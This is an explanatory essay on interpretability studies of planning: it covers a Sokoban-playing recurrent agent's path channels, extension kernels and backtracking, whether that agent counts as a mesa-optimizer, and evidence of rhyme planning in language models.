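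The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random directions of similar size.

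| Layer | Agent takes long route | Random directions | Box takes long route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions worked much better than the random ones, especially in the last layer. Still, the random directions did surprisingly well in several cases, and their success varied greatly from one set to another. After a successful edit, the decoded arrows elsewhere on the board often also changed, so the network seems to have formed a new plan around the edit.

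The 200 levels of each type were variations on only 25 simple designs. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 cases from standard difficult levels, using a more precise edit. Changing the represented direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without an obvious blunder. Edits to the agent's own path rarely worked. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one.

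Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious than Bush and colleagues about whether the agent searches. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no internal representation of a plan's value and no clear sign of several plans at once, so they tentatively concluded that the network refines one plan using heuristics. To settle whether the agent searches, researchers had to find out how the network builds a path.

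### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network's weights. They found that individual channels record the plan, so it can be read without probes. For example, a high activation in a "right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. They call these *path channels* and count 59 among the network's 96 channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions.

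To test this labeling, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier computation, but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. When they did this to the 59 path channels, the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most, but not all, of the information the agent needs to keep from one step to the next.

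Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. If the agent must push one box right across a square and later push another down across it, a long-term channel can hold "down" until the first box has passed.

The network builds paths with its *kernels*, the small grids of weights that determine how each square's activation depends on its neighbors. Let $R(x,y)$ and $D(x,y)$ be the activations for "right" and "down" at column $x$ and row $y$, with rows counted from the top. If we leave out many details, the update for "right" looks like this:

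$$R'(x,y) = f\big[\,sR(x,y) + aR(x-1,y) + bR(x+1,y) + cD(x,y-1) - mD(x,y) - w(x,y)\,\big].$$

The function $f$ keeps the result within limits. The other terms correspond to the mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues found:

- $s$ maintains an activation that is already there.
- $a$ extends a path forward. If a box would go right from the square on the left, it would arrive here and could keep going.
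- $b$ extends a path backward. If a box on the next square would go right toward a target, a box here should go right too.
- $c$ adds a turn. A box coming down from the square above could go right from here. This weight is smaller than $a$, so the network prefers straight paths.
- $m$ makes directions on the same square compete.
- $w$ subtracts activation at walls, and also stops a path from running past its target.

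These extensions start next to boxes and targets, where other weights, which read the board directly, activate the path channels.

### One box with two routes

Suppose a box is at the top left of the nine-cell grid and its target is at the bottom right. The agent can walk around outside the grid to get behind the box. Two routes along the edges are equally short. The table shows how a simplified version of the network would build both, leaving out the fainter routes through the center.

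| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box and target | "Down" at top left, "right" at bottom middle | "Right" at top left, "down" at middle right |
| Extend both ends | "Down" at middle left, "right" at bottom left | "Right" at top middle, "down" at top right |
| Compete at the box | "Down" grows stronger | "Right" fades |

After the second stage, both routes are complete. For example, "down" at middle left would bring the box to the bottom left, where "right" is already active. But the box can only go one way, so "down" and "right" now compete at the top left.

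Let $d$ and $r$ be their activations there, and take $s = 1.5$ and $m = 0.5$ as made-up weights. Ignoring the neighboring squares, the updates are

$$d' = 1.5d - 0.5r, \qquad r' = 1.5r - 0.5d.$$

If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the next values are 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42. The gap doubles each time, so after five updates "down" has reached its maximum of 1 and "right" has fallen to 0. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. They tested it on a real level with two equally good routes. The network normally dropped one within about two moves, but when they removed the kernels connecting "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

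Now suppose there is a wall in the bottom-middle cell. The network gives that cell a negative activation in the "right" channel. The kernel that extends promising paths backward also carries negative values backward, so "right" weakens at the bottom left, then "down" weakens at the middle left and finally at the box in the top left. There, "right" started slightly weaker than "down" but can now exceed it, so the box takes the open route. The network has backtracked without keeping a list of the routes it has tried.

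Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20-by-20 level, where a path growing back from the target reached a dead end and the network switched to another branch. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network drew its path through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when a path had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions.

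Finally, the network turns the box's path into a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must be on the square above it, so the agent's "down" channel copies the box's "down" channel shifted up by one square. Another set of channels picks out the part of the agent's path at its current position and passes it to the output. Editing these channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 98.9% of cases.

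### Plans that fade on a large board

This account helps explain why the agent often fails on boards much larger than those used in training, which were ten by ten squares including the outer walls. The network's output stage accepts only the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. With the probe, the agent could solve some larger levels, but far from reliably. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size.

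In one level with a misleading dead end, the agent solved the 20 by 20 version but failed on the 40 by 40 version. It failed because activation in the path channels faded as the path grew, and the network couldn't extend the path beyond 10 to 15 squares. For example, if each extension kept 85% of the previous activation, about 9% would remain after 15 squares. Boxes and targets are close enough together on the training boards that the network never had to learn stronger weights.

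Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the path by a constant. The constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text, but according to the appendix, 1.2 solved the 40-by-40 level and 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop. The appendix is more detailed, and its account makes sense. In the illustration, multiplying by 1.2 would raise the share kept from 85% to 102%, enough to sustain a path. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 119%, so activations would keep growing until they reached their limits, and the negative signals from dead ends might no longer cancel them.

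The repair is among the best evidence for the account, because the researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to make the agent succeed where it had failed. It also shows that the agent failed on the large board because it couldn't apply its rules for extending a path enough times in a row. The rules themselves were right, and the agent wasn't missing information about how boxes move. Multiplying all of the network's weights, or only those of the path channels, did not work as well.

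### A partial transition model

The extension kernels encode what actions do. The weight $a$ connects a push to the right with the square where the box would arrive, and the wall signals mark some pushes as impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say that the network has learned part of a transition model, although it was never trained to predict the next board.

The kernels encode only part of a transition model. A full model would give the whole board after a push, including the agent's new position and any paths that the box now blocks, while the kernels mainly follow one box at a time. The researchers also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes makes it choose a worse plan. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

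Unlike a heuristic, the Sokoban agent's kernels together predict consequences, at least for the positions of boxes, even though each kernel is just a local rule. They follow a box through squares it hasn't reached yet, and a problem at the end of the path can change the first push. Othello-GPT raised the same question of whether a set of local rules is just a bag of heuristics, but its rules compute the current board. The Sokoban agent's rules also have a short description, because a convolutional network applies the same kernel at every square.

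The answer to all three questions about world models is therefore yes for this agent. It represents the state of the board, which is easy because it sees the whole board. It has a partial transition model, and the edits show that it uses predicted paths to choose its moves. It also meets the definition of planning, since it forms competing paths, weakens those that fail and acts on the winner. However, it evaluates paths crudely, mostly by whether they connect a box to a target.

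### Whether the agent is a learned optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say the DRC shows that agents can be *mesa-optimizers*. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of the term requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective.

The evidence for internal search is strong, but the evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also act as a value function, because targets send positive activation along a path, obstacles send negative activation, and the network then picks the path with the stronger activation. But the same activations represent both the plan and how good it is, and nobody has found a separate part of the network that scores finished plans.

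In one experiment, researchers gave the network two partly built routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step lowered its reward in training. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. So the network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner and then suppress the alternatives, not because it compares the lengths of finished paths.

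The researchers describe this as an objective that differs slightly from the training reward, but the experiment also fits a search procedure with a built-in bias toward short paths. Calling the DRC a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if "explicitly represented" includes values spread along a path, but not if it requires a separate objective that the search uses. If we edited the network's activations to create a false target and the agent planned a complete new route to it, around any obstacles, we would have better reason to say that the agent searches for whatever satisfies a represented goal.

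On the generous reading, the result shows that model-free training can produce an internal search when conditions favor one. It is weak evidence about how common learned optimizers are, because Guez and colleagues chose a network that could repeat its computation, and Sokoban strongly rewards planning.

### Other networks

The DRC's method recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting weights and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and competition between directions in most. In the original network, the competition appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

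There is less evidence about other designs. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent built from a ResNet, a network of many layers without recurrent memory. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a ResNet, and editing the plan affected the network's moves, but they did not find the DRC's other main behaviors, such as pacing. None of these studies traced another network's planning through its weights, so other designs may build plans quite differently.

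Some agents that adapt well don't appear to plan at all. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers that learn to reach rewards in new grids by using memories of earlier exploration. An agent that works out a route should use information about the places between its position and the goal, so the researchers looked for this information when the agent made its decision, and blocked its access to memories of those places. They concluded that the agent wasn't planning a path.

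### Planning a rhyme

Language models raise a similar question, because they write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time but sometimes need to prepare for a later one. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test. In an earlier study, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the next line with "a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

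The model represented a word it would write later, and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call these *forward planning* and *backward planning* and require both for behavior to count as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that a representation of a future token affect the tokens before it. This requirement is sensible because a model that always writes the same word has predictable output but doesn't need to plan.

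Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features that represent the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. In this task, the model plans only one word ahead.

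The couplets gave a more mixed result. When the researchers edited the larger models' representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the rhyme at the end of the second often changed. The words in between changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models usually seemed to start the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then retrieve it from the first line near the end. The largest model sometimes seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

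Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They changed the rhyme by adding a direction to the activations at the end of the first line. They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to complete the rest. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the rhyme must have been leading toward it. They call this kind of planning universal in language models.

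The disagreement may be mostly about how far ahead the models plan. In the model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the attention heads that carry the rhyme usually influenced the output only toward the end of the second line. That is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's short phrases. A line that ends "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely, but the model could have chosen those words after writing the first half of the line.

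If editing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, that is also weak evidence that a model plans ahead. The edit would have the same effect on a model that selects a rhyme only at the end of the second line, using that earlier word. The line break is a better place to test because it has no rhyme of its own.

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) made this comparison in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In all the other models, patching the line break had almost no effect, though patching the rhyming word did. These models had information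 about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it from there.

These studies show that some models look ahead by selecting a word early and writing toward it. They don't show that the models compare several ways of finishing a line, which would resemble the Sokoban agent's competition between complete paths. The open models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size.

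Language models can also plan by writing out their reasoning. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them. The models turned each picture into a grid of symbols and then tried paths one after another in text, using thousands of tokens. If a path was too long for the token limit, they gave up.
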